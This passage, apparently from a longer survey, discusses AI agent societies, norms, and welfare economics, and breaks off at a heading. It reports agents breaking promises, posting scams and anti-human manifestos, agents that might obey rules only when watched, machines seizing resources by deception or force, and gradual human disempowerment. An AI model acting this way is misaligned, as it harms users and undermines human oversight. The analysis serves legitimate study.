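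Their example is the grain trade in 19th-century Chicago, where broad quality grades let people buy wheat without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade had to be 90% clean. A grain store owner could mix five tonnes of 98% clean wheat with two tonnes of 70% clean wheat and sell all seven as top grade. Farmers with the cleanest wheat got nothing extra for it. Sellers who exploit an agent's liking for badges and ratings do something similar.

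Farrell and Shalizi disagree with Coleman partly about the word "actor", which he applies to bureaucracies and they don't. They also disagree about how consistently AI systems pursue goals. Farrell and Shalizi cite research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason. But Claude Fable 5.2 led a team of agents through an eight-day project, which it could hardly have done without fairly stable goals. By List and Pettit's test, that team looks more like a company than a market.

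### What would each theory predict?

Suppose AI agents take over from every purchasing manager in an industry, while the products, costs and laws stay the same. The theories lead to different expectations about what would happen.

| Theory | Who or what acts | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Weber's social action | Owners and staff | Their purposes explain what the agents are for, but fewer of the individual trades |
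| Durkheim's solidarity | Members who feel obligation | More disputes wherever contracts are silent, unless agents have learned the same conventions |
| Granovetter's embeddedness | Partners with a shared past | More fraud and more written guarantees, unless agents remember their partners |
| Coleman's corporate actors | Whoever has resources and interests | Power moves to the side whose agents make it less dependent on the other |
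| Callon's equipped actors | Model, prompt and interface together | New rules for displaying offers change purchases, even with the same model |
| Luhmann's communications | Nobody; payments lead to further payments | Trade can continue whether or not people benefit |
| Farrell and Shalizi's social technology | People, through the technology | Losses fall on those whose qualities the summaries leave out |

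Luhmann's theory is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any price or pattern of trade, so it is more useful for describing an agent economy than for forecasting one. Callon's theory has the best experimental support so far, but nearly all of it comes from delegates in short simulations, where relationships have little time to form.

An experiment could compare his explanation with Granovetter's by running the same agents through many rounds of trade with the same display of offers. In half the markets, the experimenter would erase the agents' memories of their partners after each round. If fraud were equally common in both halves, Granovetter's theory would explain little about how these agents trade. If fraud were rarer where agents remembered their partners, the experimenter could then replace the memories with a public score for each trader. A score gives buyers much of the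 same information, so if it reduced fraud just as much, agents would need good records more than relationships.

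## Do populations of AI agents form norms and institutions?

A bad score deters a cheat only if other traders avoid people with bad scores, and they need to agree roughly on what deserves one. Agreement is easiest when nobody gains by breaking it. People drive on the left in Britain because everyone else does, and a driver who ignores this convention risks a crash. Following a norm, however, often goes against a person's own interest. A seller who tells a buyer about a fault loses money, so the norm of honesty lasts only if other people approve of those who follow it and disapprove of those who don't.

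### How people come to share rules

People who deal with one another repeatedly can settle on a rule without planning it, and newcomers learn it by imitation. Neither process explains why people follow a rule when they would gain by breaking it. In 2012, Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed an explanation based on punishment by third parties, people the wrongdoer hasn't harmed. This punishment can be as mild as criticism or a refusal to do business.

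Suppose a seller has ten customers and can gain $30 by cheating one of them. Each customer who then stops buying costs the seller $10 and loses $2 herself by shopping further away. Cheating loses the seller money only if at least four customers leave, so a customer has a reason to join a boycott only if she expects at least three others to. If two customers object only to late deliveries, three only to hidden fees, and the rest to neither, no boycott will be large enough.

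She might still leave the boycott to the others. Hadfield and Weingast answer that by taking part, she shows she still supports the rules, which helps keep the arrangement from collapsing.

A small band of hunter-gatherers can settle what counts as wrong by talking. Larger groups disagree more, so they need a shared authority, such as a court, whose rulings let people know what others will punish. People will rely on it only if its rulings are clear, stable and impartial.

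This theory assumes only that members pursue their own interests and respond to what they expect others to do. Unlike Durkheim's theory, it doesn't require anyone to feel an obligation. Software could meet these assumptions, provided that it notices punishment, is worse off for it and changes its behaviour.

### Agreeing on a letter

Language models can form a convention quickly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five turns, and its prompt didn't mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the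 oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as fast.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Even so, the groups favoured the letter M. The Llama 3.1 agents chose it 50.8% of the time in their first turn, which is no different from chance, but 56.3% of the time by their third. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents before they joined a group would have missed this bias.

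Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was one agent in a group of 48, but the agents in that group remembered only three turns, which probably made them easier to sway. If similar models ran a whole market, a firm with a few agents might be able to change the unit everyone uses to quote prices.

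The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and every group consisted of copies of one model. No agent could gain by breaking the convention, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents can maintain a norm that goes against each agent's own interest.

### Six agents and a shortage of energy

Agents had more to lose in the *AI Agent Economics* experiment (Zhang and Shang, 2026). It ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus 0.08 each time it used its model. An agent that ran out was permanently removed. The only new energy came from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which yielded 14, 22 and 34 units, and an agent needed an assignment to work on one. Agents could send messages, vote, stand for leader and transfer energy. Zhang and Shang told them to survive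 but gave them no economic role or strategy.

In the twelve worlds of the main comparison, agents solved 62 puzzles, earned 944 units and made 86 transfers, which averaged 1.6 units each. Agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge received 34 of these transfers, and 32 of those were enough to cover it. Some transfers were loans that the borrower repaid within a day. The societies were still poor, since agents stayed active for only about 11 of the 25 days on average.

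In half of these worlds, the elected leader assigned the puzzles. In the other half, agents held the same elections but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with real power made work and energy more unequal, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but also reduced the number of days when nobody was assigned a puzzle. Candidates promised puzzles to other agents ten times, all in worlds where the leader had real power. One leader gave a promised puzzle to a different agent and later admitted breaking the promise.

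In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where running out had consequences, but competition for the puzzles increased. Removing the instruction to survive changed little.

Zhang and Shang supplied the elections and transfers, and the agents added lending, rescuing one another and trading votes for work. On 18 occasions, an agent also admitted a failure, withdrew and stayed out of the next election. This looks like a norm of accountability, though the models may simply have learned from human writing that failed leaders step down.

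In another world without puzzles, no agent transferred anything. Zhang and Shang take this as evidence that agents need something to produce before they exchange. This evidence is weak because all six agents still had energy when a separate limit on model use removed them, so none needed help.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, was a much larger test. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through its owner's computer. The owner writes files that describe the agent's personality and rules. OpenClaw runs the agent at intervals, and the agent follows a checklist from Moltbook's server that includes reading recent posts and perhaps writing something. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion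 about crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether taking part changed the agents. The researchers used software that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20. If the post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been more similar to it than the earlier ones. On average they weren't, and the result was the same for a random post from the same day. Agents didn't move towards the style or subjects of their own most upvoted posts either. Li, Li and Zhou call this interaction without influence.

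Li, Li and Zhou also looked for leaders by ranking agents each day with PageRank, which gives most weight to attention from agents who themselves attract attention. Only a handful stood out on any day, and the group kept changing. The researchers then published 45 posts asking for the site's most influential users or best posts. Fifteen received a comment, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

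The study's data end on 8 February, less than two weeks after the site opened, and most people would hardly change in that time either. The before-and-after comparison includes only agents that wrote at least 40 posts, so the result applies to unusually busy accounts.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers forty days and 1.3 million posts. It records a link from one agent to another if the first responded to the second, for a total of about 1.15 million links. Only 18,855 pairs of agents had links in both directions. Their 37,710 links were 3.3% of the total, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The comparison is rough, because the 22% refers to Twitter users who follow each other rather than users who answer each other's comments.

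Spam can also lower measured reciprocity. If a group has 100 links, all returned, and one program then comments on posts by 2,900 other agents that ignore it, reciprocity drops from 100% to 3.3%, even though the original group is as sociable as before. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, three accounts wrote a quarter of all comments. But spam probably doesn't fully explain the low figure, because agents joined the discussion under their own posts only 8.6% of the time.

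Agents also rarely downvoted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,084 downvotes among 6.7 million comments. On posts, downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes, compared with typically 10% to 20% on Reddit. Downvoting takes almost no effort, so it should be the first punishment to appear if agents were enforcing norms.

### Obeying the site

Agents responded more to Moltbook itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes, then compared agents' behaviour before and after each one.

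| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day activity fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Rule against cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell by 83% |
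| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%, and the share that was spam nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer comments on your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell by 48%; authors joined their own discussions no more often |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change behaviour at once, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in their checklist. For example, the files had long recommended upvoting good contributions. After upvoting became part of the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

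Stronger instructions did not consistently come with larger changes in behavior. One sentence asking agents not to post just because time had passed came with one of the largest changes, while the daily limit on comments, a hard rule, had no visible effect. Agents also didn't answer comments more often in the four days after the checklist made this their top priority. The site was changing quickly for other reasons too, and no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

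Even where the instructions worked, agents were obeying the site rather than one another, which is closer to following an employer's orders than to following a norm. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, Moltbook had an authority on what counted as wrong, but almost no members punished wrongdoing.

### Signs of norms

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach a more favourable conclusion from a month of data on 148,000 agents. They sorted the posts in 189 larger communities into groups of similar posts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. In 69% of the communities, at least one group did. This is weak evidence, because agents that run on the same few models may write alike without sharing a norm.

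Feng and colleagues have better evidence of disapproval. In February, accounts flooded the site with lines of code that claimed to create, or "mint", a digital token. On 9 February these made up 96% of all posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of them complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached, so these agents were objecting as third parties. However, there were nearly 600,000 minting posts, about 2,000 for every complaint, and Feng and colleagues don't show that the complaints made anyone stop.

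They also found that popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post. This is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's finding, despite the apparent conflict, because theirs concerns what agents write rather than how much. Timing may explain part of the increase, since an agent whose most upvoted post happens to come early will have most of its posts after it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues cite two other favourable studies. Lin and colleagues found that agents formed communities around shared themes without human help. Manik and Wang found few toxic replies and inferred that agents regulate themselves. The larger data set does not support either conclusion very well. More than 90% of the communities with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic, and the one named for travel had no posts about travel. Insults and hate speech were rare, at 3.1% of posts and comments, but another 24.5% were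 manipulative or malicious, including many scams. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

### How much of it was human?

Some of this behaviour may have come from people. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate posts prompted by people from those the agents made on their own, using the timing of the posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular times. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3.

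Ning Li treats accounts that score below 0.5 as autonomous and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six most famous episodes, including the crustacean religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. A security breach made it possible to check the measure, because the site closed for 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall.

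But programs can post irregularly too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest surviving accounts did so, and attribute this to scripts that work in bursts. One of these accounts typically acted again after about a hundredth of a second, which no person could do. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that only 15% to 20% of active posters had some human steering, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. The true share is therefore very uncertain.

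The answer also depends on what counts as steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that an owner's files largely determine what their agent believes and discusses, even if nobody prompts it afterwards. If so, an agent that never changes its opinions may just be following instructions.

### Counting agents and their memories

Estimates of Moltbook's population range from a few thousand to 2.6 million because they count different things. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, which is the number of agents registered by 12 February. Registering an agent took a single automated request. When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them.

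Far fewer agents wrote anything. Li, Li and Zhou counted 38,830 accounts that had posted by 8 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 by 9 March. By 29 March, 175,036 had posted or commented, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* found only 4,217 agents in a sample from the first two weeks, after removing the minting posts.

The site was much quieter by spring. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted 3,479 accounts that posted between 19 April and 3 May. The busiest tenth wrote 78% of the posts. Cha and Kim looked for posts that described AI agents as a group with shared interests, threats or rights. Of the 227 authors in this part of their study, 26 wrote such posts, and two of those 26 wrote 44% of them. A few accounts therefore wrote most of the posts that might suggest the population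 was developing a common identity, and Cha and Kim accept that those accounts may have had prompts that favoured the subject.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether the agents had memories. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents had no memory from one session to the next, while *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* describes memory files that grew over time. Li, Li and Zhou say the agents had individual memories but no shared one. These statements are probably about different things, since a language model doesn't change when it reads a post, but OpenClaw can keep a file of notes for it. Whether the file mentions other agents depends on the owner's settings, and none of these studies reports checking the files. An agent with no notes about others can't return a favour or avoid an agent that cheated it. The agents in the naming game, by contrast, always saw their recent results.

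Moltbook's agents also had little reason to care about one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the agents had no real goals and received nothing for taking part. An economist could reply that such agents reveal little about agents that must earn a living. Zhang and Shang's results support this, since their agents stopped rescuing one another once energy had no consequences. So does the minting craze, which promised money and led accounts to publish more than 350,000 posts in the same format in a day. Their owners presumably told them to, though, and copying a format for profit is much easier than giving up profit to punish a cheat.

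### Agents that respond to punishment

Developers can train agents on existing rules, but rules change and leave gaps, so Hadfield proposes giving agents what she calls normative competence. A competent agent would notice that others were punishing it, work out what they objected to and adjust. She also wants agents to punish rule-breakers, for example by refusing to deal with a supplier that ignores court orders. If agents replaced human buyers and bought from anyone, suppliers would have less reason to obey the law.

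The agents in the naming game could do the simplest part of this, since they nearly always changed letters after losing points. The cause of a loss is harder to identify in a market. If a seller raises its price and adds a hidden fee in the same week, then loses three of its ten customers, it can't tell which change drove them away. An agent may also be able to discover some rules only by breaking them.

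An agent that gave in to every punishment would be easy to manipulate. A few traders could boycott honest sellers until the sellers became dishonest, much as small minorities changed the letter that some groups used. Hadfield proposes building authorities that agents can consult before they act, such as a citizens' panel whose rulings are available to software. Agents could then give less weight to punishment that no such authority supports.

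A competent agent might also learn to break rules only when nobody is watching. Hadfield therefore distinguishes competence from compliance, which means following the rules even when a violation would go unpunished.

Researchers could test whether agents learn unwritten rules by setting up markets where agents have to earn their running costs and each market has its own rule. In one, traders might boycott anyone who raised a price after quoting it, and in another, anyone who resold goods on the same day. They would move agents between markets and count how often each broke the local rule before adapting. As a comparison, other agents would lose the same number of customers at random. If these agents changed their behaviour in the same way, the first group had probably reacted to lost sales without working out the rule.

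Researchers could test compliance by hiding some trades from the other traders and seeing whether violations increased. They could also let an agent watch one trader cheat another, then have the cheater offer that agent a discount. If most agents accepted the discount, the norm would last only as long as someone else enforced it.

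## Who counts when the economy's success is judged?

Sociologists can study how agents trade, punish and imitate one another without deciding whether anything is good or bad for those agents. Economists have to decide this, because whether an allocation is Pareto efficient depends on whose gains and losses count. A welfare subject is a being whose good counts for its own sake when people judge outcomes. Economists have nearly always treated only humans as welfare subjects.

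### A short proof

Economists call Arrow and Debreu's result about market equilibria the first welfare theorem. Its proof requires a market for everything and prices that no single participant can change. It also requires everyone to choose the best bundle of goods they can afford and to have some use for a little more of something.

The proof compares costs. Suppose an alternative would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it already. Bob's new bundle must cost at least as much as his old one. If it cost less, he could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and been better off than he was. The same is true of everyone else, so the new bundles together cost more than the old ones. But firms maximise profit, so they have already chosen the most valuable production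 plan at those prices, and the economy can't produce the alternative.

Let p be the prices, xᵢ what person i has in equilibrium and yᵢ what she would get under the alternative. Then p·yᵢ ≥ p·xᵢ for everyone, with a strict inequality for Ann, so Σp·yᵢ > Σp·xᵢ. This contradicts feasibility, which requires Σp·yᵢ ≤ Σp·xᵢ.

The proof assumes that the list of people is fixed, that they choose for themselves, and that their wants don't come from the market. If an agent buys its user the wrong coffee machine, the step about Ann fails, because the user may have been able to afford a better one. The proof also fails, less visibly, if a firm changes what Ann wants. The market may serve her new wants perfectly, but she might have been better off with the old ones.

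When machines act for their own purposes, whether a market outcome is Pareto efficient can depend on who counts as a welfare subject. Suppose a machine buys ten tonnes of copper for a project of its own. If the machine isn't a welfare subject, the outcome is inefficient however well the market works, because giving the copper to a person would help her and harm no welfare subject. If the machine is a welfare subject, that transfer would harm it, so the market outcome may be efficient.

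### The theorem with machines in it

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy that includes AI. He first assigns every non-human entity one of four statuses.

| Status | What it does | Does its own good count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does what technology and its assignment dictate | No |
| Delegate | Chooses for a principal, possibly with a different objective | No |
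| Agent | Makes its own decisions in the economy | Yes, because it directs itself |
| Welfare subject | May or may not make decisions | Yes, on moral grounds such as being able to suffer |

Perrier uses "agent" more narrowly than most writers on AI. He accepts that a system can be powerful and independent without mattering morally, but none of the four statuses fits such a system well. The machine with the copper has no principal, so it isn't a delegate. It could be a tool only if its use of copper were fixed, like the amount of rain. In that case, the market would pass the test only because the model rules out taking the copper away.

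In his model, a person's welfare is W(x, r, s), where x is the goods she has, r is her rights and s is the surrounding institutions. She can therefore be worse off with the same goods if somebody manipulated her into buying them.

Perrier proves that the market outcome is efficient under seven conditions. The right-hand column gives an example of how each could fail.

| Condition | Possible failure |
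|---|---|
| Society settles who counts before trade begins | A company creates new welfare subjects to claim more resources |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | An agent gives away its user's private data |
| Delegates want what their principals want, or a charge corrects their choices | An agent prefers products with badges |
| Nobody changes another's beliefs or wants without paying compensation or answering to a rule | A chatbot persuades lonely users to spend more |
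| Prices reflect origin, quality, liability and alignment | Real and fake certificates sell for the same price |
| Everyone takes prices as given, and those who count get their best affordable bundle | A few sellers keep prices high |
| Everyone who counts could always use a little more of something with a price | A machine reaches its goal and wants nothing else |

The proof is then the same comparison of costs, with rights added to the bundles. The result is the original theorem if all machines are tools, only humans count, rights don't vary, and buyers can verify everything.

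Perrier defines a delegate's divergence D as its objective minus its principal's welfare, measured on the same scale. The principal's loss is at most D for the option the delegate chose minus D for the best option. The customer in the coffee machine example would have gained $40 from the first machine but got only $25 from the second, a loss of $15. If her agent valued the first correctly but expected her to gain $45 from the second, D was zero for the first and $20 for the second, so she could lose at most $20. If the agent had overrated both machines by $20, it would have bought the first and she would have lost nothing, because an error can cause a loss only if it differs between options.

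When one delegate hires another, their divergences add up. If an assistant overrates a product by $5 and passes the job to a negotiator that overrates it by another $5, the total error is $10, though errors in opposite directions would cancel.

### Do the conditions assume the problem away?

The third condition allows a delegate to have the wrong objective if a charge leads it to choose what its principal would have chosen. In the coffee example, a charge of more than $5 on the second machine would have this effect. But whoever sets the charge has to know that the agent overrates that machine, and therefore what the machine is worth to the customer. They could have given the agent that information instead.

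Partial knowledge can still help. An auditor who found that an agent favours whatever comes first on the page could penalise that habit without knowing anything about a particular customer. Perrier suggests audits, liability and disclosure of what developers rewarded in training. These measures could reduce the divergence, but the theorem applies only if they remove the divergence's effect completely.

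The condition on manipulation is harder to satisfy, even in principle. A fair price for changing what somebody wants depends on how much worse off the change leaves her, and that may differ according to whether it is measured by her old wants or her new ones. Perrier's model avoids this problem by giving each person a welfare function that doesn't change.

Perrier expects critics to say that these are ordinary market failures, which economists have studied for decades. He agrees, but thinks AI makes them much more common. This is plausible where buyers struggle to verify what they are buying. Suppose a genuine certificate costs $70 to produce and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a fake is worth $20. If half the certificates are fake and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay at most $60, so honest suppliers leave the market. Cheap AI-generated fakes could have this effect in many markets.

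The original theorem's conditions never hold exactly either. Economists use it mainly to find out which condition has failed in a particular market, and Perrier recommends using his version the same way. His version is less reassuring as a prediction, because he has not shown that an equilibrium satisfying all the conditions exists, and leaves this to later work. It also only compares outcomes under the same institutions, so a market can pass the test even if everyone would be better off under different laws.

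Hadfield and Koh describe a failure more specific to machines. In a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines are mutants that more than replace themselves, and buyers can't reliably tell them from ordinary machines. Prices then stop directing resources to the right uses, and the first welfare theorem fails. Even a rare mutation could matter. If one machine in a thousand is a mutant that leaves 1.1 successors on average, while ordinary machines leave one, mutants are the majority after 73 generations.

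### When machines consume

Economists normally treat the resources a machine uses as a cost of producing something for people. A self-directed actor may use resources for its own ends, which would make total output a poor measure of how people are doing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Human share | 90% | 20% |
| Human consumption | 90 | 60 |
| Machine consumption | 10 | 240 |

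If output triples from 100 to 300 while people's share of it falls from 90% to 20%, the amount they receive falls by a third, from 90 to 60. They would break even with a 30% share of the larger output, or with a 20% share if output reached 450.

People's share of the economy can therefore shrink while their living standards rise. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which people and machines accumulate capital side by side, as long as the machines respect human property. The machines' share of capital tends towards 100%. Suppose people start with 90 units of capital that grow by 2% a year, and machines start with 10 that grow by 20%. After 50 years, people own about 242 units, nearly three times as much as before, but only 0.3% of the total. Whether they live better also depends on how the machines' demand affects the prices of food,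 land and energy.

Official statistics might not reveal this change. National accounts record a new data centre as investment, which economists expect to lead to later consumption. If a machine keeps building data centres for its own purposes, the accounts will show high investment year after year even though people never benefit.

### Korinek's symmetrical economy

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops the distinction between people who consume and machines that serve them. Both are entities that absorb resources, supply labour and grow or shrink in number depending on what they absorb. People eat food and machines use electricity, but he treats the economic function as the same. Output is

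Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are human and machine labour, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivity, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. What people and machines absorb adds up to Y.

Korinek then asks which combinations of human and machine populations can last. Suppose an economy can support 100 people who each need one unit of output. If a machine needs two units of upkeep and adds only one to output, the economy can support one person fewer, but if the machine adds three, it can support one more. If land is limited, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and once a machine adds less than two units, adding more machines reduces the number of people the economy can support.

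How much each group gets depends on what it owned at the start, how productive it is and how patiently it saves. Machines could also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gives the example of a computer virus, which takes computing power without owning anything or being conscious.

Real spending may also grow at different rates for people and machines. If both groups' spending rises by 10% while the prices of what people buy rise by 3%, people's real spending grows by about 7%. If the prices of what machines buy fall by 20%, machines' real spending grows by nearly 38%. Korinek thought this divergence had already begun. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he saw companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest examples because they used more and more resources to build server farms. But people own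 those companies and can still sell the shares and spend the money, so this isn't yet fully machine consumption.

### Who would buy the products?

A common objection is that an economy without human customers would collapse. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) describes how this might happen. People lose income and spend less, firms earn less and invest less, and tax revenue falls just when governments need it to help people.

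In a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek rejects the objection, arguing that a sale to a machine is still a sale. For example, a mine can sell metal to a robot factory and spend the money on robots, with no person involved. He concludes that an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" is possible, though he doesn't think people should want one.

The two positions make different assumptions about where the money goes. Demand falls if income moves from workers to owners who neither spend nor invest it, but not if machines or their owners keep buying more machines. A slump is most likely during the transition, when shops are losing human customers and don't sell anything that robot factories need.

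A machine economy would also have to maintain itself physically. Korinek estimates that purely mental work makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. Software that did all of that work would still need power lines repaired and chip factories built, so whether such an economy could last depends at least as much on general-purpose robots as on better models.

### If institutions stop needing people

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of society without any machine rebelling, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments, companies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens.

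Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises others' prediction of how people will lose influence to AI. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their role in making decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, which can change what they value. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depends on citizens' participation. Each change makes the others easier, since people with less money have less influence on politicians, and people who get their ideas from AI may be more willing to give it power.

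The closest existing case is a state funded by oil. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI output, compares governments that would tax machines instead of workers to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, so a better lesson may be that people can remain comfortable after losing political power. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has kept both its wealth and its democracy. This supports the proposal to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on voters' work.

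**Ownership.** The simplest reply is that people could live off their property, as many pensioners do. If competition kept machines' earnings close to their running costs, the machines could save little, and the profits would go to whoever owned the computers. But most people own little. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* notes that only 7% of American tax returns include rental income, and that most of the people who report it couldn't live on it. Property is also riskier to rely on when it is the only source of income, whereas someone who loses their savings today can go back to work.

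Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an extreme case in which an AI owns all the capital, spends part of the output on its own goals and doesn't count as a welfare subject. People live entirely on a tax on the AI's capital. The best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%, whatever the AI's goals are.

The rate is this low because people live off the same capital every year. Suppose the AI has 100 units of capital, which become 125 after production, and it spends 5 on its own goals.

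| | Paid to people in year 1 | Capital in year 2 | Paid to people in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% tax | 4.8 | 115.2 | 8.5 |
| 50% tax | 60 | 60 | 7.8 |

Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. The 4% rate depends on an assumption about how people value extra consumption, and another common assumption gives a rate of about 11%. Corporate income tax could be a starting point because it already applies to non-human legal entities, but it leaves the ordinary return on capital mostly untaxed, and this tax would have to cover that return.

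The model assumes that the government collects the tax for people's benefit and that the AI neither resists nor lobbies. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is largely about whether such a government would survive, so the model shows what people could gain from keeping control but not how they would keep it.

Arbel and colleagues reply that people will still vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. Defenders of the disempowerment argument point out that formal power can outlast real power, as when British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in them. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, rather than gradually and unnoticed.

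If AI agents were aligned, so that each reliably served its principal, people could ask their agents for warnings and for help coordinating. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that cultures have had to keep people productive and that this constraint may disappear. But he thinks the convincing versions of the disempowerment argument need either misaligned AI or a small group taking power from everyone else. The main difficulty with this reply is deciding whom a ministry's or company's agents should serve. An agent can follow an organisation's goals faithfully while the people nominally in charge merely approve its decisions. Contributors to the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* also disagree about whether solving the technical problem of alignment would be enough.

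Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios include forces that speed up the decline but leave out those that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and conflict. People also respond to what they expect. For example, depositors who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore disrupt society before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

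This makes a smooth decline less likely, but people might still lose the conflict. A strike works because an employer needs the workers. If workers expect to lose that leverage within ten years, they have a reason to use it sooner, so the most serious conflict may come while machines are still far from replacing them.

Some people don't think losing this influence would be a disaster. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defines "peaceful human disempowerment" as a decline in humanity's share of wealth and power without violence or the loss of everyone's rights. Whether that would be bad depends partly on whether the AIs' lives have value.

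### If the machines might matter

Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system is a welfare subject. Some philosophers think that a being without conscious experience can't be well or badly off, while others think that having goals that can succeed or fail may be enough to have welfare. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future.

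The result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on whether machines count. Analysts add up gains and losses in money and usually approve a change if the total is positive. In the economy that grew from 100 to 300, people lose 30 and machines gain 230. The change is a loss of 30 if machines don't count, and a gain of 200 if they count equally and a unit of spending does them as much good as it does a person. An analyst who multiplies the machines' gain by the probability that they count would approve the change at any probability above 13%.

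That is a very low threshold for making everyone poorer. But the analyst could look for a version of the change that is acceptable whether or not machines count. If the machines gave people 30 of their 240 units, people would have 90, as before, and machines would have 210 instead of 10, so neither group would lose. Compensation doesn't settle the moral question, but it reduces the harm from answering it wrongly.

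Money is also a poor measure of a machine's welfare. Analysts usually value a benefit by what somebody would pay for it. Any suffering by a delegate that owned nothing would then have no weight, while a rich machine with no inner life would have a great deal. Differences in human income cause a similar distortion, but machines add another problem because a developer can choose what they want and how strongly. If resources went to whoever wanted them most, a developer could gain them by building machines with very strong desires.

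If machines count and people ignore them, companies could cause harm on a vast scale, since every copy would repeat the same bad working life. But protecting machines that don't count would mean giving up resources for nobody's benefit. Even a small chance that machines count may justify protections that require little from people, such as letting a model end an abusive conversation. Granting machines a large share of output needs much stronger evidence.

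### How much does a million copies weigh?

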